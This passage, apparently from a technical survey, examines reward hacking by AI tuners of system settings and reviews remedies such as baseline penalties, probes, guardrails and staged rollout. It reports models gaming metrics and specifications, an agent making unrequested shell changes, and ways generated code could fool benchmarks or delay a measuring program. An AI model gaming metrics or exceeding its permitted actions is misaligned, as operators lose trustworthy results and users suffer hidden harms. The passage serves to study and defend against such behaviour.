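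| TuneAgent | Kernel build options | Yes | 5.6% on a general benchmark, up to 51.8% on the Nginx web server |

Most of TuxBot's average gain comes from two in-memory databases, whose P99 latency fell to about a twentieth of its default value. The average improvement across the other 11 workloads was about 10%. All 13 workloads were benchmarks on test machines, and each session lasted only 50 rounds, so the results are weak evidence about tuning a service for months.

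Liargkovas et al., Zheng et al. and Lin et al. report no test for reward hacking, and the abstract of *An Expert in Residence* mentions none. But *MorphSched* (2026), which describes another system that writes Linux schedulers, warns that without suitable baselines, agents tend to over-optimize one metric and harm liveness, the system's ability to keep all its tasks moving.

### Tuning on a poor proxy

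One experiment in the TuxBot study comes close to a test, because it separates the proxy reward from the true objective. It compared TuxBot with MLOS, a tuner that uses Bayesian optimization. In some runs, the tuners received the application's own performance figures. In others, they received only instructions per cycle (IPC), the average number of instructions the processor completes per clock cycle. The table gives the change in application performance on 11 workloads. It leaves out two on which MLOS and the other conventional tuners caused extreme slowdowns.

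| What the tuner received | TuxBot | MLOS |
|---|---|---|
| Application performance | +87.2% | +50.5% |
| Many system readings | +64.0% | Not tested |
| IPC only | +47.2% | −24.1% |

MLOS left the applications slower than under default settings when its reward was IPC. Reward hacking could produce this result, since a processor that keeps checking an empty queue completes many instructions without doing useful work. However, Liargkovas and colleagues report application performance but not the IPC that MLOS reached, so the search may have failed to raise IPC.

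TuxBot improved the applications even when it received only IPC, which suggests that its knowledge of the knobs helped. Part of the difference between TuxBot and MLOS is because TuxBot stopped changing settings after round 30, while MLOS kept trying new ones during the final measurements. A language model may also stay close to conventional settings whatever the reward. That makes it a safer tuner, but it doesn't show that the model can recognize when a setting games the metric.

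### Feedback without training

A model with fixed weights can't acquire a lasting habit from the tuning reward, as a coding model can in training. But its next proposal depends on the earlier results in its prompt. For the example web service, the prompt might show that P95 latency fell from 500 milliseconds to 400 and then to 200 as the timeout became shorter. These results favor an even shorter timeout, even though the gains come from failed requests.

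Pan, Jones and colleagues (2024), in *Feedback Loops With Language Models Drive In-Context Reward Hacking*, call this kind of behavior *in-context reward hacking*. It occurs when a model in use causes harmful side effects by optimizing a stated or implied objective. In one of their examples, an agent trying to increase engagement on Twitter rereads its earlier posts and makes them more controversial, which raises both engagement and toxicity. The team placed models in simulated text environments, gave them feedback after each action, and reported that both the proxy objective and the side effects increased.

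"Feedback Loops With Language Models Drive In-Context Reward Hacking" distinguishes two mechanisms. In *output refinement*, the model revises its earlier output, much as a tuner shortens a timeout a little further. In *policy refinement*, the model changes its overall approach, which a tuner might do after the validator rejects a proposal.

Other studies found similar behavior without any change to the weights. In *Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement* (2024), one language model repeatedly revised its work to satisfy another that scored it. The scores could rise while quality as people would judge it stalled or fell. The effect was stronger when the two models shared context. *Honesty to Subterfuge* (2024) found that GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini could learn to game a task's specification just by reflecting on their earlier attempts. The paper calls this in-context reinforcement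 learning, the same term Zheng and colleagues use for sched-agent's loop. None of these experiments involved a tuner, and a live tuner's score usually comes from the machine instead of another model.

In-context effects normally end with the session, but stored records can carry them into the next one. Liargkovas and colleagues found that TuxBot did better with advice based on three records than with no memory, but worse with advice based on only the most similar record, because that record steered the search toward poor settings.

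A frozen model can also contribute to reward hacking without responding to feedback. If the surrounding program keeps whichever proposal measures best, that selection can be enough to cause reward hacking, as it would be with random proposals.

### Gaming with only a few moves

In *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, Çağatan and Zhao (2026) tested models that could choose only from a short list of actions. They converted AI Safety Gridworlds, a set of nine small puzzles for testing reinforcement learning, into text. A model moves through a grid and collects an observed reward, while a hidden score measures how well it does what the designers intended. The prompts gave the grid and the permitted moves but not the goal.

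In one puzzle, the agent is supposed to water tomatoes, but it can use a bucket to make them all look watered. The bucket is like a knob that affects a tuner's own sensor. GPT-5-mini averaged 13.3 points on the observed reward but only 3.4 on the hidden score. Nobody had told the model to water the tomatoes, though, so the gap doesn't show that it knowingly cheated.

Another puzzle rewards a boat for crossing arrows on a circular track. GPT-5-mini began to move back and forth over one arrow instead of completing laps. Çağatan and Zhao count this as reward hacking, but it earned less of the observed reward than completing laps did. GPT-5-mini averaged 9.4 points, while Qwen3-235B-Thinking, a reasoning model, completed laps and averaged 24.1. In the web service, by contrast, the harmful timeout earns the best score.

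### Training on the tuning reward

Çağatan and Zhao also trained four smaller models, with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters, on the observed reward. Before training, the models scored near the bottom on both measures. Afterward, the two largest earned about 22 points of observed reward in the boat race, but their hidden scores were near zero. They found the rewarding arrow almost at once and then never tried a full lap, which would have earned more. Prompts that encouraged exploration delayed a similar failure in another puzzle but did not prevent it. A language-model tuner could get stuck in the same way, because the knowledge that gives it a good start may also keep it from trying anything else.

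TuneAgent's training resembles the reward-model experiments, because GPT-4o-mini's estimate stands in for measured performance. Lin and colleagues acknowledge that the estimate may differ from real results on unfamiliar workloads or hardware. The performance part of the reward adds up the following quantity over all the changes the model makes:

(P_new − P_base) / P_base × (1 + λ·C/C_max)

P_base and P_new are the estimated performance before and after a change, C is the complexity of the change, C_max is the maximum complexity, and λ sets the weight given to complexity. If λ is 0.5, one very simple change with an estimated gain of 6% earns a reward of 0.06. Six changes of maximum complexity, each with an estimated gain of 2%, earn 6 × 0.02 × 1.5 = 0.18. If all six relieve the same bottleneck, together they might speed up the machine by only 3%, which is half the real gain for three times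 the reward.

Lin and colleagues do not report this behavior, and their trained model improved performance in the final measurements on real machines. The estimate may also have had limited influence, because rewarding only the answer format produced more than half of the 7-billion-parameter model's improvement over its untrained version.

The coding results apply more fully when a language model writes code and trains on how fast that code is measured to run, as the false GPU speedups showed. Unlike a small numeric policy, such a model could also develop emergent misalignment.

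A company can also turn a frozen tuner into a trained one by using its session logs to train the next version, much as Cursor does with its coding model. MIRI's *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026) describes how such a loop can amplify an unintended behavior. An OpenAI reward model meant to encourage a nerdy personality gave higher scores to outputs that mentioned goblins and similar creatures. Models trained with it learned to mention them, and OpenAI spread the behavior by training other models on their outputs.

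### Numbers, code and commands

A model's opportunities for reward hacking also depend on what it can change. With a shell, which accepts typed commands, a model can usually set every knob that a validator would allow. It can also edit files, stop programs and replace the script that calculates the metric. A shell therefore usually allows every exploit available through the validated knobs, as well as others. Under Skalse and colleagues' definition, a pair of rewards that is hackable on a small set of policies is also hackable on any larger set that contains those policies.

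This argument rests on logic, since no published experiment seems to have counted the exploits that one tuning model finds through each interface. The closest evidence comes from Liargkovas and colleagues, who gave an agent shell access while it tuned a database benchmark. The agent turned off processor cores, greatly increased the amount of changed data that Linux could hold in memory before writing it to disk, and replaced the disk scheduler. They present these actions as mistakes and do not say whether the changes improved the agent's score.

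The table compares the systems with an unrestricted shell. Its entries are inferences about what each interface allows.

| What the model controls | Can a harmful choice pass the checks? | Can the system behave differently during a test? | Can the model change the measurement? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Validated knobs (TuxBot) | Yes | Yes, if the readings reveal the test | Only if a knob affects it |
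| Kernel build options (TuneAgent) | Yes | Not by changing options, because the build is fixed | Only if an option affects it |
| Scheduler code (sched-agent) | Yes | Yes, if the code can identify the test program | Possibly, by delaying the program that measures |
| A shell | Yes | Yes | Yes |

A scheduler decides when each program runs, so generated code could give priority to a program with a benchmark's name or delay the program that records slow responses. Sched-agent's verifier checks for unfair treatment and tasks that never run, so it might catch the cruder versions of these tricks.

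### What a validator can miss

A validator that checks each value separately can accept a harmful combination. Liargkovas and colleagues watched MLOS tune Memcached, a program that keeps frequently used data in memory. P99 latency rose from about 1.4 milliseconds to more than 60 after MLOS combined heavy network polling, limits on how deeply idle processors could sleep, and very long turns for each task. Each value was within its permitted range.

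Later, MLOS set the processor's minimum speed above its maximum, and latency reached 15 milliseconds while throughput stayed within 0.4% of its normal value. MLOS was tuning to reduce latency, so these were failed trials, not reward hacking. If its reward had been throughput, the reward would have barely changed, giving MLOS little incentive to leave that setting.

All the tuners in the main comparison used the same typed interface, so validation alone can't explain TuxBot's better results. On Xapian, a search engine, P99 latency under MLOS rose from about 49 milliseconds to more than 80 seconds. Requests queued up, and the service didn't recover during the session. Under TuxBot, P99 latency on the same workload was about 39 milliseconds.

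A single valid option can also remove a protection that the metric doesn't measure, as turning off fsync does in PostgreSQL. Linux includes defenses against attacks that exploit the way processors run instructions ahead of time, but they can slow the machine. An example prompt from Lin and colleagues labels these defenses as decreasing the performance target. A kernel without them can still compile, start and score well on a speed benchmark. The researchers do not say that TuneAgent's kernels left these defenses out.

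Nor can a validator correct the wrong goal. For batches of 39 short tasks and one long one, sched-agent wrote a scheduler that runs the longest task first. Suppose two processors must run 39 one-second tasks and one ten-second task:

| Order | Last task finishes | Average finish time of short tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Short tasks first | 29 seconds | 10.3 seconds |
| Longest task first | 25 seconds | 14.6 seconds |

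Running the longest task first helps someone who needs the whole batch but delays people waiting for separate short tasks. A scheduler that does this and one that doesn't could both pass every safety check. Sched-agent infers the goal from the workload, so the language model may choose the wrong metric before any tuning begins. In Zheng and colleagues' tests, Claude Opus classified all eight batch workloads correctly, while the smaller Claude Sonnet failed.

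### Could the model refuse to game the metric?

A language model could reject a setting based on what the metric is for. It may infer from the name "request timeout" that a very short limit will cause errors, even if the prompt contains no error rate.

The gridworld study offers some support. In the boat race, telling Qwen3-235B-Instruct to complete laps raised its average hidden score from −9.1 to 22.0. The reasoning version reached 48.4 without being told the goal. Stricter instructions also greatly reduced GPT-5's cheating on the impossible coding tasks described earlier. An operator could tell a language-model tuner to reduce latency without increasing errors.

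But recognizing a problem doesn't always stop the behavior. In the boat race, GPT-5-mini noted in its reasoning that it had been moving back and forth, and then continued. A model can also score well by accident. In another gridworld, Qwen3-235B-Thinking scored well for not avoiding a tile that could shut it down, but Çağatan and Zhao found that it had mistaken the tile for an item to collect.

Evidence is mixed on whether more capable models reward-hack less. *Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement* found less reward hacking with GPT-4 than with GPT-3.5, while Pan, Jones and colleagues conclude that neither prompting nor larger models mitigate the problem. The two studies used different tasks, so their results don't necessarily conflict.

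The output format can also prevent a refusal. TuneAgent's prompt for yes-or-no options lets the model answer only that an option increases the target, decreases it or has no clear effect. The model cannot answer that a security protection is worth the loss of speed. TuxBot's models return a short justification with each proposal, so they can at least record a concern, although the validator doesn't act on it.

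Even a model that usually refuses may not be reliable enough for repeated tuning. Suppose it has a 99% chance of avoiding a harmful timeout in each round, independent of the other rounds. Over 30 rounds, the chance that it proposes the timeout at least once is 1 − 0.99³⁰, or about 26%. If it does, the resulting low latency would appear in the next prompt as the best result so far, which could make the model more likely to propose the timeout again.

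## Which remedies for reward hacking carry over?

A remedy for reward hacking can carry over to a numeric tuner if it needs only a trusted way to run the system and a measure of how far the tuner has moved from that baseline. Remedies that depend on language, or on a network's internal representation of cheating, don't carry over. Tuning also has safeguards that language-model training mostly lacks, such as limits on each setting and groups of machines left at their old settings, but each misses some kinds of reward hacking.

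An operator who finds a fault in the reward can correct it, as Cursor did when it began to count broken tool calls as failures. Other remedies have to work against faults nobody has found yet.

### Staying close to a trusted baseline

*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) defines reward hacking relative to a *base policy*, such as typical human driving in a traffic simulator. A metric counts as a proxy if it has a positive correlation, r, with the true reward across the situations and actions that occur under the base policy. Reward hacking occurs when optimizing the proxy leads to a lower true reward than the base policy earns.

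This definition is less strict than the one by Skalse and colleagues, under which almost any imperfect metric is hackable. It also allows for a correlation that is strong in past data but breaks down once an optimizer reaches situations the base policy rarely produces.

The definition leads to a guarantee. Let g be the metric's gain over the base policy, in standard deviations. The gain in true reward, also in standard deviations, is at least

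(g − √((1 − r²)·χ²)) / r.

An optimizer can subtract a penalty of σ√(1 − r²)·√χ² from the metric. Any policy that still scores higher than the base policy must also have a higher true reward. Here σ is the metric's standard deviation under the base policy, and χ² is the chi-squared divergence, the sum of (q − p)²/p over all combinations of situation and action, where p and q are the shares of time that the base policy and the new policy spend on each combination.

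For example, suppose the operators of the web service have used three timeouts. One was so long that requests piled up (used in 20% of hours), one was a sensible default (78%), and one was so short that many pages failed (2%). The metric scores them 0, 10 and 14, but their true values are 0, 10 and −5. The correlation between the metric and the true value is still 0.80, because the operators rarely used the short timeout.

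| Policy | Metric | Penalty | Metric minus penalty | True value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same mix as in the past | 8.1 | 0 | 8.1 | 7.7 |
| Always the default | 10.0 | 1.3 | 8.7 | 10.0 |
| Default 96% of the time, short timeout 4% | 10.2 | 1.2 | 8.9 | 9.4 |
| Always the short timeout | 14.0 | 17.0 | −3.0 | −5.0 |

The penalty makes the tuner choose the 96% mixture instead of always choosing the short timeout. This mixture is better than past practice, although it uses the harmful timeout twice as often.

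Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, argue that this guarantee is weak. Their method considers every possible true reward that has correlation r with the proxy, and maximizes the result under the worst of them. The guaranteed gain becomes

r·g − √(1 − r²)·√(χ² − g²).

For the 96% mixture, the first formula guarantees a true gain of at least 1.1, while this one guarantees at least 1.7, which is the actual gain. Liu and colleagues report that worst-case rewards in five test environments were better than with the earlier method.

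### What the baseline costs a tuner

The natural base policy for a tuner is the expert's default settings. But both guarantees cover only settings that the base policy sometimes uses. If the operators had never tried the short timeout, χ² would be infinite for any policy that used it, so the penalty would rule out that timeout. It would also rule out an untried setting that was much better than the default.

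This drawback could be serious. In the SelfTune study, one cluster moved to a much longer interval than the default and another to a shorter one. A baseline that always used the default would have ruled out both changes.

An engineer could widen the baseline by running many settings at random for a while, but the penalty may still be too strong. With 100 settings used equally often, a policy that always uses one of them has a χ² of 99. The best of the 100 might score 2.5 standard deviations above the average, which exceeds the penalty only if r is above about 0.97. To estimate r, the operator has to measure the true objective at least some of the time.

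### Why penalizing actions may not be enough

Developers of language models usually penalize the KL divergence between the new policy's choices and the original model's. Gao and colleagues found that this penalty had the same effect on true quality as stopping training early. Laidlaw and colleagues show that a penalty on choices can fail when those choices have lasting effects. In their blood glucose simulator, a policy can give only slightly less insulin than the base policy at each dose, but the patient's glucose still ends up far outside the healthy range.

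A cooling controller could have the same problem. Suppose that every five minutes it has a 0.1% chance of switching to a mode that saves energy but wears out a pump, and then stays there. The chance that it is in the harmful mode by the end of a day is 25%. If the chance per step doubles to 0.2%, the chance by the end of a day rises to 44%, although the KL divergence of each decision is only about 0.0004 nats. The paper proves that for almost any penalty on choices alone, there is an environment where the penalized score rises while the true reward falls.

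Laidlaw and colleagues penalize changes in the *occupancy measure*, the share of time a policy spends taking each action in each situation. This makes no difference for a chatbot that answers single prompts, because its answer doesn't affect the next prompt, or for a tuner whose rounds are independent. But a tuner's choices can affect later rounds, because databases build up maintenance work, buildings store heat and dissatisfied users leave. The usual language-model penalty could therefore be too weak for many tuners.

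They also prefer χ² to KL divergence because it penalizes a policy much more heavily for spending time in situations that the base policy rarely reaches. If a policy spends 1% of its time in a situation that the base policy reaches one time in a million, this adds about 0.09 to the KL divergence but about 100 to χ².

### Results in five environments

The occupancy measure is hard to calculate directly, so the team trained a second network, a discriminator, to distinguish the new policy's behavior from the base policy's. The discriminator's output estimates how much more often the new policy reaches a situation than the base policy does, and the training program lowers the reward accordingly. To do the same, a tuning team would need recordings of both policies. The cooling study produced such recordings by alternating its tuner with the old controller, but did not use them to train a discriminator.

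Three of the environments were the traffic, pandemic and glucose simulators that Pan and colleagues had used. Laidlaw and colleagues swapped the proxy and true rewards in the glucose simulator, so the proxy favored cheap treatment and the true reward was the patient's health. The fourth environment was the puzzle in which a robot can make tomatoes look watered without watering them. In the fifth, a language model with 1.4 billion parameters was trained with a small reward model as the proxy, and a much larger one served as the true reward. The table gives the median true reward over five runs, with traffic and glucose in thousands.

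| Environment | Base policy | Proxy without penalty | Best penalty on actions | Best penalty on occupancy | Trained on true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.29 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
| Pandemic | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −10.24 | −2.65 |
| Glucose | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −47.6 | −43.4 |
| Tomato puzzle | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.33 | 9.17 | 8.54 |
| Language model | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.94 | Same as on actions | Not tested |

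Optimizing the proxy without a penalty did worse than keeping the base policy in all five environments. The best occupancy penalties improved on the base policy in all four simulators, but penalties on actions gave no meaningful improvement in two of them. These results are the most direct evidence that the same remedy can work for both controllers and language models, though none of the controllers ran a real system.

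Staying near the baseline also gave up some of the possible improvement. The best occupancy penalty achieved about 85% of the improvement from training on the true reward in the traffic and glucose tasks, but only about 21% in the pandemic simulator.

These figures are optimistic because the researchers used the true reward to find the best penalty strength, which an operator usually can't do. In traffic, the best coefficient was 0.00004. At a quarter of that strength, the median result was about −54, almost as bad as with no penalty. Stronger penalties weren't always safe either. According to the team's theory, a penalty of σ√χ² should keep any policy from leaving the baseline. But in the glucose simulator, a penalty of that strength on situations and actions gave a median of −113.3, well below the base policy's −72.6. The discriminator's errors may partly explain this.

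For the language model, the main benefit of the χ² penalty over the KL penalty was more consistent results across training runs. GPT-4o-mini compared the trained models' answers with the original model's. The five models trained with the χ² penalty won 52% to 54% of comparisons, while those trained with the KL penalty won 12% to 54%, because reward hacking occurred in one run.

### Detecting unusual behavior

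A trusted baseline can also help operators detect reward hacking after training. Pan and colleagues' Polynomaly task gives a detector a *trusted policy*, which people have confirmed to be acceptable though not the best possible. The detector must then decide whether another policy is acceptable or problematic without seeing the true reward.

The detectors run the unknown policy and, at regular intervals, compare its action probabilities with those of the trusted policy in the same situation. The score is either the average difference over the run or the gap between the smallest and largest differences. The table shows the best detector for each task. AUROC is the chance that a random problematic policy scores higher than a random acceptable one, so 50% is no better than guessing.

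| Task | Best AUROC | Problematic policies caught | Acceptable policies flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Merging traffic, wrong weights | 81.0% | 7 of 7 | 3 of 3 |
| Merging traffic, speed measured only near the merge | 74.6% | 9 of 9 | 4 of 7 |
| Merging traffic, speed in place of commute time | 71.4% | Unclear | Unclear |
| Traffic bottleneck, wrong weights | 88.9% | 9 of 9 | 2 of 3 |
| Pandemic, political cost left out | 88.1% | 6 of 6 | 1 of 7 |

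The last two columns are calculated from the paper's policy counts and F-1 scores, which account for both missed problems and false alarms. They use the threshold that gives the best F-1 score, which nobody could choose without already knowing which policies should be flagged. In the first task, that threshold flagged every policy, so the detector didn't distinguish between good and bad ones. For the third task, the published score doesn't match any whole number of policies.

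No detector worked on every task, as each had an AUROC below 60% on at least one. On the pandemic task, the detector that used the range scored 88.1%, while the two that used averages scored 45.2% and 59.5%.

Even the best false-alarm rate would be a problem in a large fleet. Suppose 10 of 1,000 tuned services are harmful, and a detector catches all 10 but also flags one in seven of the others. About 141 of its roughly 151 alarms would be false.

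In production, the trusted policy could be the old controller or a configuration that engineers have checked over a long period. But the detector has little to compare when a tuner applies one definite setting at a time. If a scheduler's trusted policy always uses a six-second interval, then 6.1 seconds and ten minutes are both completely different from it by these measures. An engineer would have to measure distance differently, such as by the change in the setting or in the system's readings. With any of these measures, the detector checks how unusual a policy is, so it can miss a small harmful change and flag a large improvement.

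### Remedies that need language or readable internals

*Inoculation prompting* is a remedy for emergent misalignment. During training, developers give a language model an instruction that permits or requests the bad behavior, then omit it when the model is in use. They hope the model will connect the behavior with the instruction and not become generally worse. Betley and colleagues' security-course experiment worked similarly. But permission can backfire, as it did with Jose and Stastny's documents that presented hacking as acceptable.

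Inoculation prompting doesn't carry over to a numeric tuner. The tuner can't read an instruction that changes the meaning of a reward, so Bluefin makes the same update to a timeout whatever anyone says about it. It also has no broader behavior for the instruction to protect. Even if the method did carry over, it wouldn't stop the tuner from choosing the harmful timeout, because it targets the wider effects of cheating and not the cheating itself.

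Other methods read or change a language model's internal activity. In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Realistic Scenarios Through Representation Engineering*, Meek, Cox and colleagues (2026) tested several of these methods on Qwen3.5-27B, an open model, using the impossible coding tasks described earlier. They started with 103 recorded attempts, 42 of which ended in a successful hack. Another language model labeled the sentences in which Qwen hacked or explicitly declined to. They then compared Qwen's average internal activity for the two kinds of sentence and found a direction, v, that distinguishes hacking from declining.

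A *probe* measures how strongly the model's current activity points in that direction. *Steering* changes the activity. One version, called activation capping, subtracts (p − τ)·v from the activity only when the probe's reading p exceeds a threshold τ. The team also used optimization to find steering vectors that made honest responses more likely and hacking responses less likely.

Without any intervention, the model hacked 27% of the impossible tasks and solved 75% of the corresponding ordinary ones. Adding an optimized vector cut hacking to 0%, and the model solved 82% of the ordinary tasks. Capping reduced hacking to 3% or less without a significant loss of ability. A list of principles in the prompt reduced it to 2%, but Meek and colleagues expect prompts to become less effective over long sessions. They tested only one model and relied on another model's labels, so the exact rates may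 not hold elsewhere.

These methods could help with a language-model tuner if its operators can access its internal activity. They don't apply to Bluefin, because its only learned value is the current setting, w, and capping w would only limit that setting.

Engineers could read the internal activity of the cooling tuner's networks, but those networks learned to predict energy use and plant readings, so there is no reason to expect that activity to contain a direction that represents cheating. An engineer could train a probe to predict a particular harm, such as an uncomfortable room, but would need measurements of that harm to train it. Using those measurements directly as a limit or a guardrail would usually be simpler.

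### Hard limits and safe exploration

A tuner's actions are few enough for engineers to have each one checked before it takes effect. *SafeSABR* (2026) describes such a check for video streaming over Starlink satellite internet. A learned policy requests a bitrate, which determines picture quality, and a separate program predicts whether the download would run the player's buffer too low. If it would, the program lowers the bitrate to the highest one that passes the check, or to the lowest available if none passes.

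Suppose the buffer holds six seconds of video and must keep at least two, the connection carries 3 megabits a second, and each piece of video lasts four seconds. The policy requests 8 megabits a second, but that download would take 10.7 seconds and playback would stop. At 5 megabits a second it would take 6.7 seconds, which is still too long. At 2.5 megabits a second it would take 3.3 seconds and leave 2.7 seconds in the buffer, so the program chooses that bitrate.

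This check only lowers the bitrate, so a policy rewarded mainly for avoiding interruptions could request the lowest quality every time and still pass. A tuner with such a check also needs to record the setting that actually ran, or it could attribute the good result at 2.5 megabits to its request for 8. *SafeSABR* records each intervention, which makes it possible to attribute results to the right setting.

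*Safe Bayesian optimization* applies limits when the safe range isn't known in advance. It starts from a setting that engineers trust and tries a new one only if a surrogate model predicts with high confidence that it will be safe. A typical rule requires the predicted safety measure, minus two standard deviations, to stay above a limit.

Suppose the web service's safety measure is the share of requests that succeed, with a lower limit of 99%. At a timeout of 1,000 milliseconds, 99.9% of requests have succeeded. The surrogate predicts the same rate at other timeouts, with a standard deviation of up to one percentage point. Under the correlation formula given earlier, with ℓ at 200 milliseconds, the tuner can move about 95 milliseconds from a known setting, and each successful trial lets it move further.

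With steps of that size, the fifth trial would use a timeout of 525 milliseconds and the sixth 430. The slow pages in this service take 500 milliseconds, so a tenth of all requests would suddenly fail in the sixth trial. The surrogate would not predict this, because it is built on the assumption that nearby timeouts give similar results. The tuner would move back after the failure, but the method would never detect out-of-date pages, because they count as successful requests.

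### Falling back when conditions look unfamiliar

*Online Safety Assurance for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2020) proposes switching to a safer default policy when a learned controller's decisions no longer seem reliable. It tested three warning signals on a controller that chooses video bitrates: unfamiliar inputs, uncertainty about the value of the controller's decisions, and uncertainty about which action to take. The first two were promising, but the third worked much worse. These were early results on a single application.

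The cooling plant's automatic return to its old controller was a simpler version of this safeguard. A warning triggered by unfamiliar inputs could come sooner, before the tuner broke any limit.

Warnings for unfamiliar inputs and for high uncertainty may both miss reward hacking under ordinary conditions. The harmful timeout improves the metric in normal traffic, so the inputs look familiar. A controller that has used it many times can also predict its reward accurately, so its uncertainty would be low even though the timeout is harmful.

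### Guardrails, gradual release and comparison groups

Laidlaw and colleagues point out that constraints, which would include guardrail metrics, don't remove the problem of specifying a reward, because someone still has to choose them. A guardrail on errors would stop the short timeout but not a cache that serves old pages. Also, if the guardrail allows 1% of requests to fail and each failure improves the latency figure, the tuner will tend to let just under 1% fail.

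*Staged rollout* limits the damage from a bad setting. Operators apply a new setting to a few machines first, watch the guardrails, and extend it only if nothing goes wrong. Suppose a service receives 100 million requests a day and a new timeout makes 10% of them fail. In one day, a full release would cause 10 million failures, while a release to 1% of machines would cause 100,000. If the system automatically restored the old setting on those machines within an hour, only about 4,200 requests would fail.

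Automatic reversal can't undo every harm. If a power failure corrupts a database that has been running without fsync, turning fsync back on doesn't recover the data. Reversal also doesn't help with a harm that first appears after the rollout is complete, unless someone still has a reason to suspect the change.

Small harms can also accumulate over many rounds of tuning. Suppose the guardrail compares each setting with the previous one and allows the error rate to rise by up to 0.5 percentage points. If the tuner adds 0.4 points in each of 20 rounds, every change passes, but the total increase is 8 points. Comparing each setting with a *held-out control group*, a set of machines that stay at the default throughout, reveals the problem by the second round, when the difference reaches 0.8 points and exceeds the limit.

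Detecting a small harm with a control group takes a lot of data. By a common rule of thumb, detecting a difference δ between two groups requires about 16·p(1 − p)/δ² observations in each, where p is the normal failure rate. If 1% of pages are normally incomplete, detecting a rise to 1.1% takes about 158,000 pages in each group. Automatic checks could cover that many quickly on a busy service. People checking 200 pages a day from each group would need more than two years.

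The comparison can also mislead operators if the tuned machines affect the control group. Suppose two groups each receive the example service's usual 900 fast requests and 100 slow ones, and average 95 milliseconds. The tuner finds a setting that passes all the tuned group's slow requests to the control group. The tuned group's average falls to 50 milliseconds and the control group's rises to about 132, although the average over all requests is still 95. A reward based on the difference between the groups would strongly favor this setting. Operators could avoid the error by comparing groups that don't share traffic.
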